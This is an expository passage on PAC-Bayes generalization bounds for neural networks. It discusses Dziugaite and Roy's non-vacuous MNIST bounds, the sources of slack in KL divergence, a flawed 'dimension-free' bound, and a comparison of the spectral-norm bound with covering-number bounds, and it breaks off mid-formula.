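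Each step draws one set of noise values, adds them to the weights, and computes the slope of the objective with respect to every wᵢ and sᵢ and to σ. The slope from a single draw is noisy but correct on average. The procedure ran for 200,000 steps on each network. Because it also adjusts the means wᵢ, it can find weights that tolerate more noise. Langford and Caruana had suggested that shifting the weights might tighten their bound.

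The prior must be chosen independently of the training data, even though the best value of its variance σ² depends on that data. Dziugaite and Roy therefore used an infinite list of candidates, σ² = 0.1 × e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, ..., with neighbours about 1% apart. They gave candidate j a share 6δ/(π²j²) of the failure probability. These shares add up to δ, so the bound holds for all candidates at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Using candidate j adds 2 ln j + ln(π²/6) nats to the bound's complexity term. At a variance of e⁻⁶, j is about 370 and this adds about 12 nats, far less than the KL divergences below. They treated σ² as continuous during the optimisation and rounded it to a value on the list afterwards.

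No formula gives the average error of the noisy network on the training images, so they estimated it from 150,000 draws of the weights. A standard confidence interval for the estimate adds between 0.001 and 0.002. They allowed a failure probability of 0.01 for this step and 0.025 for the PAC-Bayes bound, so each final bound holds with probability 0.965.

### The bounds they obtained

The table gives their results. The errors of the noisy networks include the small allowance for sampling.

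| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, trained network | Training error, noisy network | Test error, noisy network | KL divergence (nats) | PAC-Bayes bound | Upper bound on VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 | 26 million |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 | 56 million |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 | 26 million |
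| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 | 66 million |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 | 187 million |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 | 121 million |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 | 26 million |

The first bound in the table, 0.161, can be reconstructed from its KL divergence of 5,144 nats. The log terms add roughly 27 more, and dividing the total by n − 1 = 54,999 gives 0.094. The bound is the largest population risk p for which kl(0.028||p) is at most 0.094. The square-root form would give 0.028 + √(0.094/2), or about 0.245, so using the kl form reduces the bound by about a third. The few remaining training errors also raise the bound substantially, since the same divergence would give 0.090 if the noisy network made none.

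The divergence averages about 0.011 nats per weight for the smallest of these bounds and 0.004 for the largest network, compared with 22 nats for a 32-bit description of each weight. An average this low means the great majority of the weights have posteriors almost identical to their priors.

For this reason the bounds grow slowly with network size. Doubling the single hidden layer from 600 to 1,200 units doubles the number of weights but raises the divergence by only 16%. The bounds still grow, while the test error of the trained networks stays the same or falls. The network with the worst bound, 0.223, had a lower test error than the one with the best bound. So the bounds show that all these networks generalise to some extent, but they do not rank them correctly.

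The last row tests whether the bound responds to what the network has learned. Dziugaite and Roy gave the training images random labels, and a network with 600 hidden units still fitted them with an error below 1%. Such a network cannot predict new labels, and its bound is vacuous, as expected. The 1.352 in the table is the square-root penalty alone, which they report because the kl form can never exceed 1. The kl form would give about 0.99.

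This vacuous bound is higher than it would have been if the optimisation had returned the prior. The divergence would then have been zero, the noisy training error about 0.5, and the bound a little over 0.5. Instead, the optimisation stopped at a noisy training error of 0.112 with a very large divergence. Gradient descent on the bound finds a good posterior, but not necessarily the best one.

### Comparison with capacity bounds and with a test set

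The upper bounds on the VC dimension are between about 470 and 3,400 times the number of training images. The true VC dimension could be smaller, so these upper bounds alone do not prove that every VC bound must fail. But the VC dimension is at least roughly proportional to the number of weights, and Dziugaite and Roy point out that 72 units in the first hidden layer are enough to make VC bounds vacuous on MNIST. Those units have 72 × 784 = 56,448 incoming weights, more than the number of training images. A bound based on VC dimension alone also does not distinguish the network trained on true labels from the one trained on random labels.

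Norm-based capacity bounds can in principle distinguish these two networks, because they depend on the size of the trained weights. In an appendix, Dziugaite and Roy computed such a bound, based on Rademacher complexity, for a network with a single hidden layer of 600 units. It uses the path norm, which is found by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and adding up the products. For this network, with pixel values of at most 1, the penalty is about 0.09 times the path norm divided by the margin. The bound can therefore be informative only if the path norm is less than about 11 times the margin. Before training, with the usual random weights, the path norm is about 390.

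To get a tighter bound, they started from much smaller weights, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 instead of 0.04, and picked the best margin after seeing the data without adjusting the bound for that choice. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the training data, before the training error fell much below 50%. The margins grew during training, but the path norm grew faster. Penalising the path norm during training brought the bound below 1 only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stayed at 20% to 30%, and even then the bound was no better than the 50% error of random guessing.

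PAC-Bayes clearly does better in this comparison, but the comparison covers only one Rademacher bound, and Dziugaite and Roy say that informative bounds may exist under the same or similar assumptions. The Rademacher bound also covers the deterministic network, while the 16% PAC-Bayes bound covers only the noisy one. The majority-vote argument for linear classifiers may not work for a network with hidden layers, so a guarantee for the trained network itself needs a separate argument.

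The means wᵢ moved during the optimisation, so the final noise could have been centred on a different network from the one that training found. To check this, they drew 10,000 sets of weights from Q and measured how far each lay from the centre, relative to the amount of noise on each weight. In every experiment with true labels, the originally trained weights were closer to the centre than all 10,000 draws. With random labels, the weights moved considerably.

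Bounds computed from the 10,000 test images were around 3%, and the PAC-Bayes bounds were five to seven times as large. Training the prior on part of the data can narrow this gap, but Dziugaite and Roy did not do that here.

The experiments also do not explain why ordinary training finds networks that tolerate so much noise. Dziugaite and Roy started from the hypothesis that stochastic gradient descent finds a good solution only if a large volume of nearby solutions is almost as good. Their bounds show that such a volume exists around these networks, but not that training must lead to one.

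### Slack from independent noise

Most of the gap between the 16% bound and the 3% test error comes from the KL divergence. With a noisy training error of 0.028, the divergence would have to fall from 5,144 to about 300 nats for the bound to reach 5%. The two known reasons why the computed divergence may be far larger than necessary are the shape of the noise and the fact that many weight vectors compute the same function.

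Independent noise on each weight cannot represent dependence between weights. Suppose that 100 weights affect the output only through their sum, that the prior has standard deviation 1, and that predictions stay accurate when the sum, divided by 10 to put it on the same scale as a single weight, has noise of standard deviation up to 0.1. With independent noise, each weight must have a standard deviation of 0.1, which adds 1.8 nats per weight to the KL divergence, or 181 nats in total, not counting the means. A Gaussian with correlated noise could be narrow in the direction of the sum and as wide as the prior in the other 99 directions. Its predictions would be equally accurate, and its KL divergence would be only 1.8 nats.

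Hinton and van Camp had already noted that their cost overestimates the information in the weights when the noise is correlated. They hoped that training with this cost would find weights for which independent noise is adequate, but they had not yet tested this. MacKay had told them that the correlations between weights are significant around the solutions that standard training finds.

Describing all correlations between weights is impractical because, for the network with 471,000 weights, the full covariance matrix has about 110 billion distinct entries. Dziugaite and Roy propose looking for small groups of strongly dependent weights and fitting covariances only within those groups.

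The layers of a network also constrain each other's noise. *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* (Pitas, 2019) studies mean-field posteriors, which have independent noise. One of its proofs shows that an error in one layer can grow, at worst, by the product of the Frobenius norms of all the later weight matrices. The noise an early layer can tolerate therefore depends on the size of the weights after it, and separate Gaussians do not represent this dependence.

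### Slack from redundant weights

The PAC-Bayes theorem requires only the divergence between distributions over functions. The formula above gives the divergence between distributions over weights, which is never smaller and can be much larger, because different weights can give the same function.

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network, along with their noise, can increase the divergence from the prior without changing the noisy network's predictions. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, because the smaller outgoing weight cancels the tenfold increase in the unit's output. But the sum of the squared weights rises from 2 to about 100. If each weight originally has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 and the prior is a Gaussian centred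 at zero with standard deviation 1, the divergence is 4.6 nats. After the weights and noise are rescaled, it is 54.1 nats.

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, use this freedom to tighten the bound. For each hidden unit, they look for the factor that minimises the divergence. The resulting bound holds for the original noisy network because the factors do not change the network's predictions. They prove that for a Gaussian prior centred at zero there is a single best set of factors, and that adjusting one unit at a time converges to it.

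They tested this on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a convolutional network with about 5.2 million weights for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The KL divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its previous value and the bounds to about half, as expected from a penalty that contains its square root. Some vacuous bounds became informative.

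These gains do not carry over directly to Dziugaite and Roy's 16% bound. Rouchouse and colleagues started from a simpler bound, with a prior centred at zero and the same noise on every weight. On MNIST, the prior had a standard deviation of 1 and the noise 0.03. This difference alone adds 3 nats per weight to the KL divergence, almost 300 times the total divergence per weight in the 600-unit network above.

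Rescaling can repair part of such a mismatch. For a hidden unit with 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, the width terms total about 2,390 nats. Suppose the incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and the outgoing weights divided by 10. The noise on the incoming weights widens to 0.3, which is closer to the prior, while the noise on the outgoing weights narrows to 0.003. The width terms then total about 640 nats. Dziugaite and Roy's optimisation adjusts the noise on each weight and the width of the prior directly, so it has already removed much of this excess.

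Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of h units has h! equivalent orderings. A posterior concentrated around one ordering could be spread evenly over all of them without changing any prediction. If the prior treats the hidden units alike, this spreading lowers the divergence, but Dziugaite and Roy show that it does so by at most ln h!, because the spread-out distribution still gives each set of weights at least 1/h! of its original density.

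For h = 600 the limit on the saving is about 3,240 nats. Taking that off a divergence of 5,144 would lower the bound from 0.161 to about 0.095, but the calculation does not apply to the network in the table, because its prior is centred at a random starting point and so already distinguishes the hidden units. No one has a practical way to compute the saving either, since that requires a useful lower limit on the divergence between the original posterior and its spread-out version. Centring the prior at the starting point was meant to avoid this problem, because prior and posterior agree on the ordering of the units if training does not reorder them.

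The direct remedy is to treat all equivalent weight vectors as a single point. *PAC--Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces* (2026) does this by defining the prior and posterior on the smaller space of these points, called a quotient space. For rescaling, Rouchouse and colleagues show that the divergence on such a space is never larger than the one they compute, but that for the natural choice of space it has no usable formula, even with Gaussian noise on the weights.

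Some work uses symmetries of the input data, such as the fact that a rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, prove that averaging a network's features over such transformations never increases the KL divergence. Armin Beck and Peter Ochs's *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) belongs to the same line of research. These methods gain from knowledge about the task and change the classifier, whereas removing redundant weights only corrects how the bound is calculated.

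### A "dimension-free" bound with a gap in its proof

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) aims to remove the number of weights from the bound. Its prior is a Dirichlet process, a distribution over possible data sources that generates random distributions scattered around a chosen base distribution. The training algorithm maps each data source to a set of weights, so a distribution over sources becomes a distribution over weights. This mapping cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the posterior and prior over weights is at most the divergence between the corresponding Dirichlet processes, which does not depend on the size of the network.

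This much is correct, but the final theorem uses a different quantity. It divides the data space into a finite number of cells, 256 in the MNIST experiments, and computes the divergence from the number of training examples in each cell. As Vashishtha notes in the discussion of limitations, the full divergence is the largest value over all such partitions, so the value for any one partition can be smaller. The PAC-Bayes theorem requires the divergence between the weight distributions, and the proof does not show that the value for one partition is at least as large as that divergence.

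The theorem cannot hold as stated. It allows any partition, including one with a single cell, for which the formula gives a divergence of exactly zero. The population risk would then be almost equal to the empirical risk for every training algorithm, even one that memorises its examples. This is false in Seldin's example of students and birthdays, where a memorising classifier has an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of at least 1/4.

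Using the full divergence does not fix the result, because the divergence is infinite when the base distribution is continuous, like the uniform one in the experiments. In that case, a distribution drawn from the prior process gives positive probability to the exact training examples with probability zero, whereas one drawn from the posterior process always does. The bounds of roughly 9% that the paper reports for convolutional networks are therefore not valid guarantees.

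The paper's case against priors over weights is also weaker than it looks. Its comparison bound of 148%, for a network with 101,770 weights, uses a prior of standard deviation 1 and the same noise of 0.048 on every weight. The mismatch between those two widths adds about 2.5 nats per weight to the KL divergence, which accounts for nearly all of the 148%. With noise fitted to each weight, Dziugaite and Roy had obtained a bound of 16% for a network with more than four times as many weights, though on the easier task of telling two classes apart.

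## Feed-forward networks: the spectral-norm formula and the tighter covering-number bound

Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16% required a long optimisation for each network, and it covers only the noisy version of that network. Neyshabur and colleagues used PAC-Bayes theory to derive a formula that bounds the population risk of the deterministic network from the norms of its weight matrices, without a search for a posterior. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved a covering-number bound of the same general form. Its main factor is never larger than the PAC-Bayes formula's and is sometimes much smaller, so this is the clearest case of a PAC-Bayes bound that is looser than a capacity bound.

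The network has d layers of weights, with matrices W₁, ..., W_d, and at most h units in each layer. (In this section d counts layers, not input dimensions.) It computes

f(x) = W_d φ(W_{d−1} φ(... φ(W₁x))),

where φ is the ReLU function. Every input has length at most B. In the formulas, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the spectral norm, ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the Frobenius norm, and L̂_γ(f) is the share of training examples on which the margin is γ or less. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1−δ, every choice of weights satisfies

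L(f) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + O( √( (B² d² h ln(dh) · ∏‖Wᵢ‖² · Σ(‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖²) + ln(dn/δ)) / (γ²n) ) ).

### How far noise can move the outputs

The proof starts with a lemma about perturbed weights. Add a noise matrix Uᵢ to each Wᵢ, with ‖Uᵢ‖ at most ‖Wᵢ‖/d. Then for every input of length at most B, the vector of output scores moves by at most

e · B · ∏‖Wᵢ‖ · Σ(‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖).

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. Let Δᵢ be the distance between the noisy and the original output of layer i. It starts at Δ₀ = 0, because both networks receive the same input. At layer i+1, the error has two parts:

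- **Old error.** The noisy matrix stretches the error from earlier layers by at most ‖Wᵢ₊₁‖ + ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖, which is at most (1 + 1/d)‖Wᵢ₊₁‖. The ReLU in between cannot increase the error, because two numbers are never further apart after ReLU than before it.
- **New error.** The noise matrix also acts on the original signal. That signal has length at most B‖W₁‖···‖Wᵢ‖, so this part is at most ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖ times that length.

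Now divide each error by the largest length the signal could have at that layer, and write rᵢ = Δᵢ/(B‖W₁‖···‖Wᵢ‖). The two parts combine into

rᵢ₊₁ ≤ (1 + 1/d) rᵢ + ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖/‖Wᵢ₊₁‖.

Each layer therefore adds its own relative noise, and each later layer multiplies the accumulated noise by at most 1 + 1/d. Over d layers, the combined factor is at most (1 + 1/d)ᵈ, which is less than e. Multiplying r_d by B∏‖Wᵢ‖ gives the lemma.

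### From the noisy network to the fixed one

The margin lemma turns a PAC-Bayes bound on the noisy network into a bound on the fixed one. Let Q be the distribution of the noisy weights. Suppose that, with probability at least one half over the noise, no output score moves by γ/4 or more on any allowed input. Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the training sample,

L(f) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + 4√( (KL(Q||P) + ln(6n/δ))/(n−1) ).

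To prove this, we discard every draw of the noise that moves some score by γ/4 or more, and let Q′ be the distribution of networks given by the remaining draws. For a network drawn from Q′, the gap between any two scores differs from the same gap in the fixed network by less than γ/2.

If the fixed network misclassifies a new example, its margin there is zero or negative, so the drawn network's margin is below γ/2. The fixed network's population risk is therefore at most the probability that the drawn network has a margin of γ/2 or less. Similarly, if the drawn network has a margin of γ/2 or less on a training example, the fixed network has a margin of at most γ there. The ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem, applied to Q′ with every margin of γ/2 or less counted as an error, relates the drawn network's error rate on new examples to its error rate on the training set.

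The remaining step is to replace Q′ by Q in the penalty. If Z is the probability of keeping a draw and Q″ is the distribution of the discarded draws, then

KL(Q||P) = Z·KL(Q′||P) + (1−Z)·KL(Q″||P) − H(Z),

where H(Z) is the entropy of a coin with probability Z and is always below 1. Divergences are never negative and Z is at least 1/2, so KL(Q′||P) is at most 2(KL(Q||P) + 1).

Unlike the majority-vote argument for linear classifiers, the lemma removes the randomness without doubling the error, but it counts correctly classified training examples with small margins as errors. The 4 in front of the square root comes mostly from an early version of the PAC-Bayes theorem that Neyshabur and colleagues used. With the square-root form from the first section, the penalty would be about √(KL/n), a quarter as large.

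### The largest noise the margin allows

Neyshabur and colleagues take P = N(0, σ²I) and Q = N(w, σ²I), where w is the vector of all the weights. The KL divergence is then |w|²/(2σ²), where |w|² is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms, so they look for the largest σ that still meets the condition of the margin lemma.

Multiplying the layers of a ReLU network by positive constants whose product is 1 does not change its function, so we can assume that all layers have the same spectral norm β, where βᵈ = ∏‖Wᵢ‖.

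The perturbation lemma needs the spectral norm of the noise. For an h × h matrix whose entries are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, a standard result on random matrices gives

probability that ‖Uᵢ‖ > t is at most 2h·e^(−t²/2hσ²).

If we set this bound equal to 1/(2d) and take a union bound over the d layers, then with probability at least one half every noise matrix has norm at most σ√(2h ln(4dh)). By the perturbation lemma, the outputs then change by at most eBdβᵈ⁻¹σ√(2h ln(4dh)), which must not exceed γ/4.

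This condition would determine σ, but it contains β, which depends on the trained weights, and the prior must not depend on them. The solution is a grid of candidate values β̃ that the analyst fixes in advance, close enough together that every relevant β lies within β/d of one of them. Replacing β by its neighbour on the grid changes βᵈ⁻¹ by a factor of at most e, so the proof uses

σ = γ / (42 · d · B · β̃ᵈ⁻¹ · √(h ln(4dh))).

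The 42 is 4√2·e² rounded up. One e comes from the perturbation lemma and the other from the grid.

The grid can be short, because the theorem is trivially true for extreme values of β. If βᵈ is below γ/2B, no score exceeds γ/2 in absolute value, so every margin is at most γ and L̂_γ equals 1. If βᵈ is above γ√n/2B, the penalty exceeds 1. Covering the range in between takes at most d·n^(1/2d) grid points. With three layers and 60,000 examples, that is 19 points, and the union bound over them adds about 3 nats.

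Substituting σ into |w|²/2σ² gives

KL(Q||P) = O( B² d² h ln(dh) · ∏‖Wᵢ‖² · Σ(‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖²) / γ² ),

and the margin lemma turns this into the theorem.

### What the formula gives for a small network

Take three layers of 600 × 600 weights, B = γ = 1, spectral norms of 1 and squared Frobenius norms of 100. The value β = 1 is convenient, and the calculation below assumes that it lies on the grid. Then ln(4dh) is 8.9 and

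σ = 1/(42 × 3 × √(600 × 8.9)) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

A typical weight in this network is about 0.017 in magnitude, so the noise is less than 1% of that. The divergence is 300/(2σ²), or about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ nats. With 60,000 training examples, the penalty in the margin lemma is about 1,800. It would fall below 1 only with more than 200 billion examples.

The network has 1.08 million weights, so the divergence is close to 12,000 nats per weight. With 32-bit weights, at 22 nats each, the finite-class bound has a penalty of about 14. That bound is also vacuous, but it is 130 times smaller than the one from the spectral-norm formula. For comparison, Dziugaite and Roy's optimisation reached a total divergence of 5,144 nats on a network with one hidden layer of 600 units.

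### The covering-number bound

Bartlett and colleagues measure each weight matrix by its (2,1) norm, written ‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁ here. Each unit has a vector of incoming weights, and the (2,1) norm is the sum of the lengths of these vectors over all units in the layer. If inputs have length at most B, their bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

L(f) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + √( B² · ∏‖Wᵢ‖² · (Σ(‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁/‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3))³ / (γ²n) ).

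The exact bound of Bartlett and colleagues uses the actual lengths of the training inputs in place of B. It can also use each matrix's distance from a fixed reference matrix. For a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its own input, the identity matrix is a sensible reference. Bartlett and colleagues used the formula mainly to put the margins of different networks on a common scale, not to compute a guarantee.

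The proof covers the layers one at a time, starting from a single matrix. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n inputs of a layer, and let A be the weight matrix, with one column for each unit. The product XA is a sum of matrices that each have only one non-zero column, which is a multiple of a column of X. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sizes of these matrices add up to at most a·b, where a is the (2,1) norm of A and b is the square root of the sum of squared entries of X.

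Suppose we draw k of the pieces at random, with probabilities proportional to their sizes, then rescale and average them. The average differs from XA by about ab/√k, so some choice of k ≈ a²b²/ε² pieces has an average within ε of XA. A layer with h inputs and h units has at most 2h² possible pieces, so the logarithm of the covering number is at most about (a²b²/ε²)·ln(2h²). The (2,1) norm enters through this argument, which is known as Maurey's sparsification lemma.

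In a whole network, an approximation error in layer i grows by at most a factor equal to the product of the later layers' spectral norms. The proof divides the total error ε among the layers. If layer i's share is εᵢ, the layer adds cᵢ²/εᵢ² to the bound on the log covering number, where cᵢ is proportional to ‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁/‖Wᵢ‖. The total is smallest when εᵢ is proportional to cᵢ^(2/3). It then equals (Σcᵢ^(2/3))³/ε², which is the source of the unusual exponents in the bound.

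Finally, Bartlett and colleagues combine the covers at many values of ε to bound the Rademacher complexity. Their loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ.

### Why the covering-number factor is never larger

Both penalties contain B²∏‖Wᵢ‖²/γ². What remains to compare is

d²h · Σ(‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖²) in the PAC-Bayes formula and (Σ(‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁/‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3))³ in the covering-number bound.

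Bartlett and colleagues show with two standard inequalities that the covering-number factor is at most the PAC-Bayes factor.

1. **Within a layer.** Let ρ₁, ..., ρ_h be the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of the h units. The (2,1) norm is their sum, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁ ≤ √h·‖Wᵢ‖_F.

2. **Across layers.** Write aᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁/‖Wᵢ‖. Jensen's inequality says that the cube of an average is at most the average of the cubes. Applied to the numbers aᵢ^(2/3), it gives (Σaᵢ^(2/3))³ ≤ d²·Σaᵢ².

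Together these give (Σaᵢ^(2/3))³ ≤ d²·Σaᵢ² ≤ d²h·Σ(‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖²), which is the claim. The two factors are equal when all units within each layer have weight vectors of the same length and the ratio aᵢ is the same in every layer.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, each with an incoming weight vector of length 1. The (2,1) norm is 1,000 and its square is a million. The squared Frobenius norm is 1,000, and multiplying it by h = 1,000 also gives a million. Now suppose only ten units have weight vectors of length 1 and the other 990 have all-zero weights. The squared (2,1) norm is then 100, while h times the squared Frobenius norm is 1,000 × 10 = 10,000. The PAC-Bayes factor is 100 times larger, and its penalty is ten times larger because of the square root.

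The gain across layers is smaller. The covering proof would give the factor d²·Σaᵢ² if it divided the error equally among the layers. This is at most d² times the factor from the best division, or 9 times for a three-layer network.

The proof compares only the main factors. In the PAC-Bayes proof, the constants multiply the penalty by about 119, not counting logarithms. In the covering proof, the conversion to Rademacher complexity and the margin loss contribute factors of 2, 12 and 2, or 48 in total, but combining many covers adds a logarithm of the sample size that the PAC-Bayes proof does not have. The PAC-Bayes formula can therefore give the smaller number when all units have equal norms. When a wide layer has a few dominant units, the covering-number bound is smaller despite its extra logarithm.

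### How the comparison changed in 2017

The first preprint of Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of the absolute values of a layer's weights, ‖Wᵢ‖₁, instead of the (2,1) norm. Neyshabur and colleagues compared their formula with that version and found that neither was always better. If the norms are the same in every layer, the comparison is between √h·‖Wᵢ‖_F for the PAC-Bayes bound and ‖Wᵢ‖₁ for the preprint's. In a dense layer of 1,000 × 1,000 weights of equal size, the square of the PAC-Bayes quantity is 1,000 times smaller than the square of the preprint's. If each unit has only a few significant weights, the two are similar, and if most units have none, the preprint's bound is smaller.

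The revised version of Bartlett and colleagues replaced ‖Wᵢ‖₁ with the (2,1) norm, which is never larger. In the dense layer this removes the whole factor of 1,000. Neyshabur and colleagues added a paragraph to the final version of their paper in which they call the new bound "always better" than theirs and say the two match when all hidden units have the same norm. The older comparison, which suggests that each bound is tighter in some regime, still appears just before that paragraph. Their remaining arguments for the PAC-Bayes proof are that it is simpler and that other choices of prior and noise might improve it.

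### When either bound beats the VC bound

The VC dimension of a fully connected ReLU network with d layers of h units is of order d²h², up to logarithms, which gives a penalty of about √(d²h²/n). Neyshabur and colleagues compare this with the case most favourable to the norm-based bounds, in which B²∏‖Wᵢ‖²/γ² is about 1. This ratio cannot be much smaller, because then no training example could have a margin of γ.

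With equal norms in every layer, the PAC-Bayes factor is d³h·‖W‖_F²/‖W‖². It is below d²h² when

‖W‖_F²/‖W‖² < h/d.

The ratio on the left, called the stable rank, lies between 1 and h. It is small when a few directions account for most of the matrix, for example because many units have similar weights. For a matrix of independent random entries it is proportional to h, so neither norm-based bound can be expected to improve on the VC bound in that case. The corresponding condition for the covering-number bound is ‖W‖₂,₁ < (h/√d)·‖W‖, which is easier to meet because ‖W‖₂,₁ is at most √h·‖W‖_F.

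The network with three layers of 600 units has a stable rank of 100 in each layer, which is below h/d = 200, so the PAC-Bayes formula passes this test. The table gives this network's main factors. The last column is √(factor/60,000), the penalty without constants or logarithms.

| Bound | Main factor | Penalty before constants, 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 3.24 million | 7.3 |
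| PAC-Bayes formula | 1.62 million | 5.2 |
| Covering numbers, all units with equal norm | 1.62 million | 5.2 |
| Covering numbers, 100 units with all the weight | 270,000 | 2.1 |

The last row is the most favourable case for the covering-number bound. A spectral norm of 1 limits each unit's weight vector to length 1, so a squared Frobenius norm of 100 requires at least 100 active units. All four bounds are vacuous even before their constants are included. The constants and logarithms in the PAC-Bayes proof raise that bound from 5.2 to the 1,800 calculated earlier.

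### Where the PAC-Bayes proof loses

At the chosen noise level, the outputs of the example network barely change. For a fixed input, the noise in layer i changes a given output score by approximately a·Uᵢz, where z is the signal entering the layer and a describes how the later layers pass a change on to that score. Both vectors have length at most 1 in the example, so the change is normally distributed with a standard deviation of at most σ. For the three layers together, the standard deviation is at most √3·σ, or about 0.0002. The margin lemma allows a change of 0.25, more than a thousand times that standard deviation.

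Part of this slack comes from loose constants and is easy to remove. The perturbation lemma allows each noise matrix a norm of up to a third of the weight matrix's norm, but here the proof limits it to about 1%. Using the 1% limit directly, with a finer grid for β, would allow noise almost seven times larger and reduce the KL divergence by a factor of about 47. The tail inequality for random matrices also bounds the noise norm at 103σ, while a 600 × 600 noise matrix typically has a norm of about 2√h·σ, or 49σ. Correcting this too would bring the divergence down to about 6 × 10⁷. With the sharper PAC-Bayes theorem, the penalty would then be about 32, still far too large.

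The margin lemma requires that the noise barely change the network's output on any input in the ball. For a fixed input, the standard deviation of the change is at most σ per layer. But an input chosen after the noise is drawn can line up with it, and the change in the first layer can then grow to about σ√h. New examples do not depend on the noise, so this requirement is far stricter than necessary, and it is the source of the factor h in the formula. The covering proof needs a good approximation only on the training inputs.

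The spectral-norm proof uses one noise level for all weights, so in the layer with ten active units, the 990 idle units receive the same noise as the others and contribute just as much to ‖Uᵢ‖. The noise must therefore be small enough for 1,000 units, although only ten matter. In the covering-number bound, idle units add nothing to the (2,1) norm. Dziugaite and Roy avoid this problem by giving each weight its own noise level.

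The product ∏‖Wᵢ‖² measures how much the network could stretch a signal if every layer stretched it in the worst direction. If each spectral norm is 2 instead of 1, this product multiplies the divergence by 64 in a three-layer network and by about a million in a ten-layer one. The covering-number bound contains the same product, so the product does not explain why the PAC-Bayes formula is looser. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the Rademacher complexity of the class of ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r is at least proportional to r. A capacity bound of this type therefore cannot avoid the product. Their lower bound does not include the sum over layers, so a better upper bound might still reduce that sum.

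### Attempts to narrow the gap, up to 2026

In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) blame the looseness on equal noise for all weights and on the use of random-matrix norms. They replace the posterior N(w, σ²I) with N(w, σ²R), in which the covariance matrix R can differ between directions. A "sensitivity matrix" A describes how strongly each direction affects the output, and it must satisfy |f_{w+u}(x) − f_w(x)| ≤ |Au| for all inputs x and all noise vectors u, where the left side is the largest change in any score. For a given A, an approximate minimisation of the KL divergence has a simple solution:

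R = (I + c·AᵀA)⁻¹, with c proportional to |w|²/γ².

The posterior is narrow in sensitive directions and nearly as wide as the prior in the others.

The result depends on the choice of A. The choice that Yi and colleagues describe as always valid treats all directions within a layer alike, and its bound has h² where the formula of Neyshabur and colleagues has h ln(dh). For three layers of 600 units, this makes the main factor about 80 times larger. The bound is larger because the proof uses the Frobenius norm of a layer's noise, about hσ, instead of its spectral norm, about 2√h·σ.

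A second choice of A replaces h² with the number of classes K, on the argument that a network with K outputs reacts to small changes in the weights along at most K directions per layer. With K = 10, this would improve on h ln(dh) by a factor of about 450 in the example. But the proof replaces the change in the output with its first-order Taylor approximation and drops the remainder, so the required inequality does not follow for noise of a fixed size. The K directions also differ from one input to the next, whereas the proof needs one matrix A for all inputs. The bound with K is therefore not yet proved. Even if it were valid, the constants in the proof would give a penalty of about 114 for the example network with ten classes.

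Recent capacity bounds have improved on the VC bound without relying on spectral norms alone. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent and Alves, 2025) uses Schatten quasi-norms, which add up powers of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions). For small powers, the sum is close to the rank, the number of non-zero singular values. If the weight matrices have rank r, the number of examples needed is then of order d²hr, up to logarithms, which replaces one factor of h in the VC bound with r. In the example network the rank must be at least 100, and at exactly 100 the main factor would be 540,000, a third of the PAC-Bayes factor. For larger powers, the bound behaves more like a norm-based one.

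Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, remove the product of norms with an argument close to PAC-Bayes. They start from the prior probability of a small ball of functions around the trained one, where distance measures how much two functions' losses differ. If the posterior is the prior restricted to this ball, its KL divergence from the prior is the logarithm of one over the ball's prior probability. All functions in the ball have nearly the same gap between population and empirical risk, so the guarantee for the posterior also holds for the trained function, with an extra term for the size of the ball.

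For fully connected networks, their penalty is, up to constants, logarithms and some simplifications,

√( (1/n) · Σ (hᵢ + hᵢ₋₁) · d_eff(i) ),

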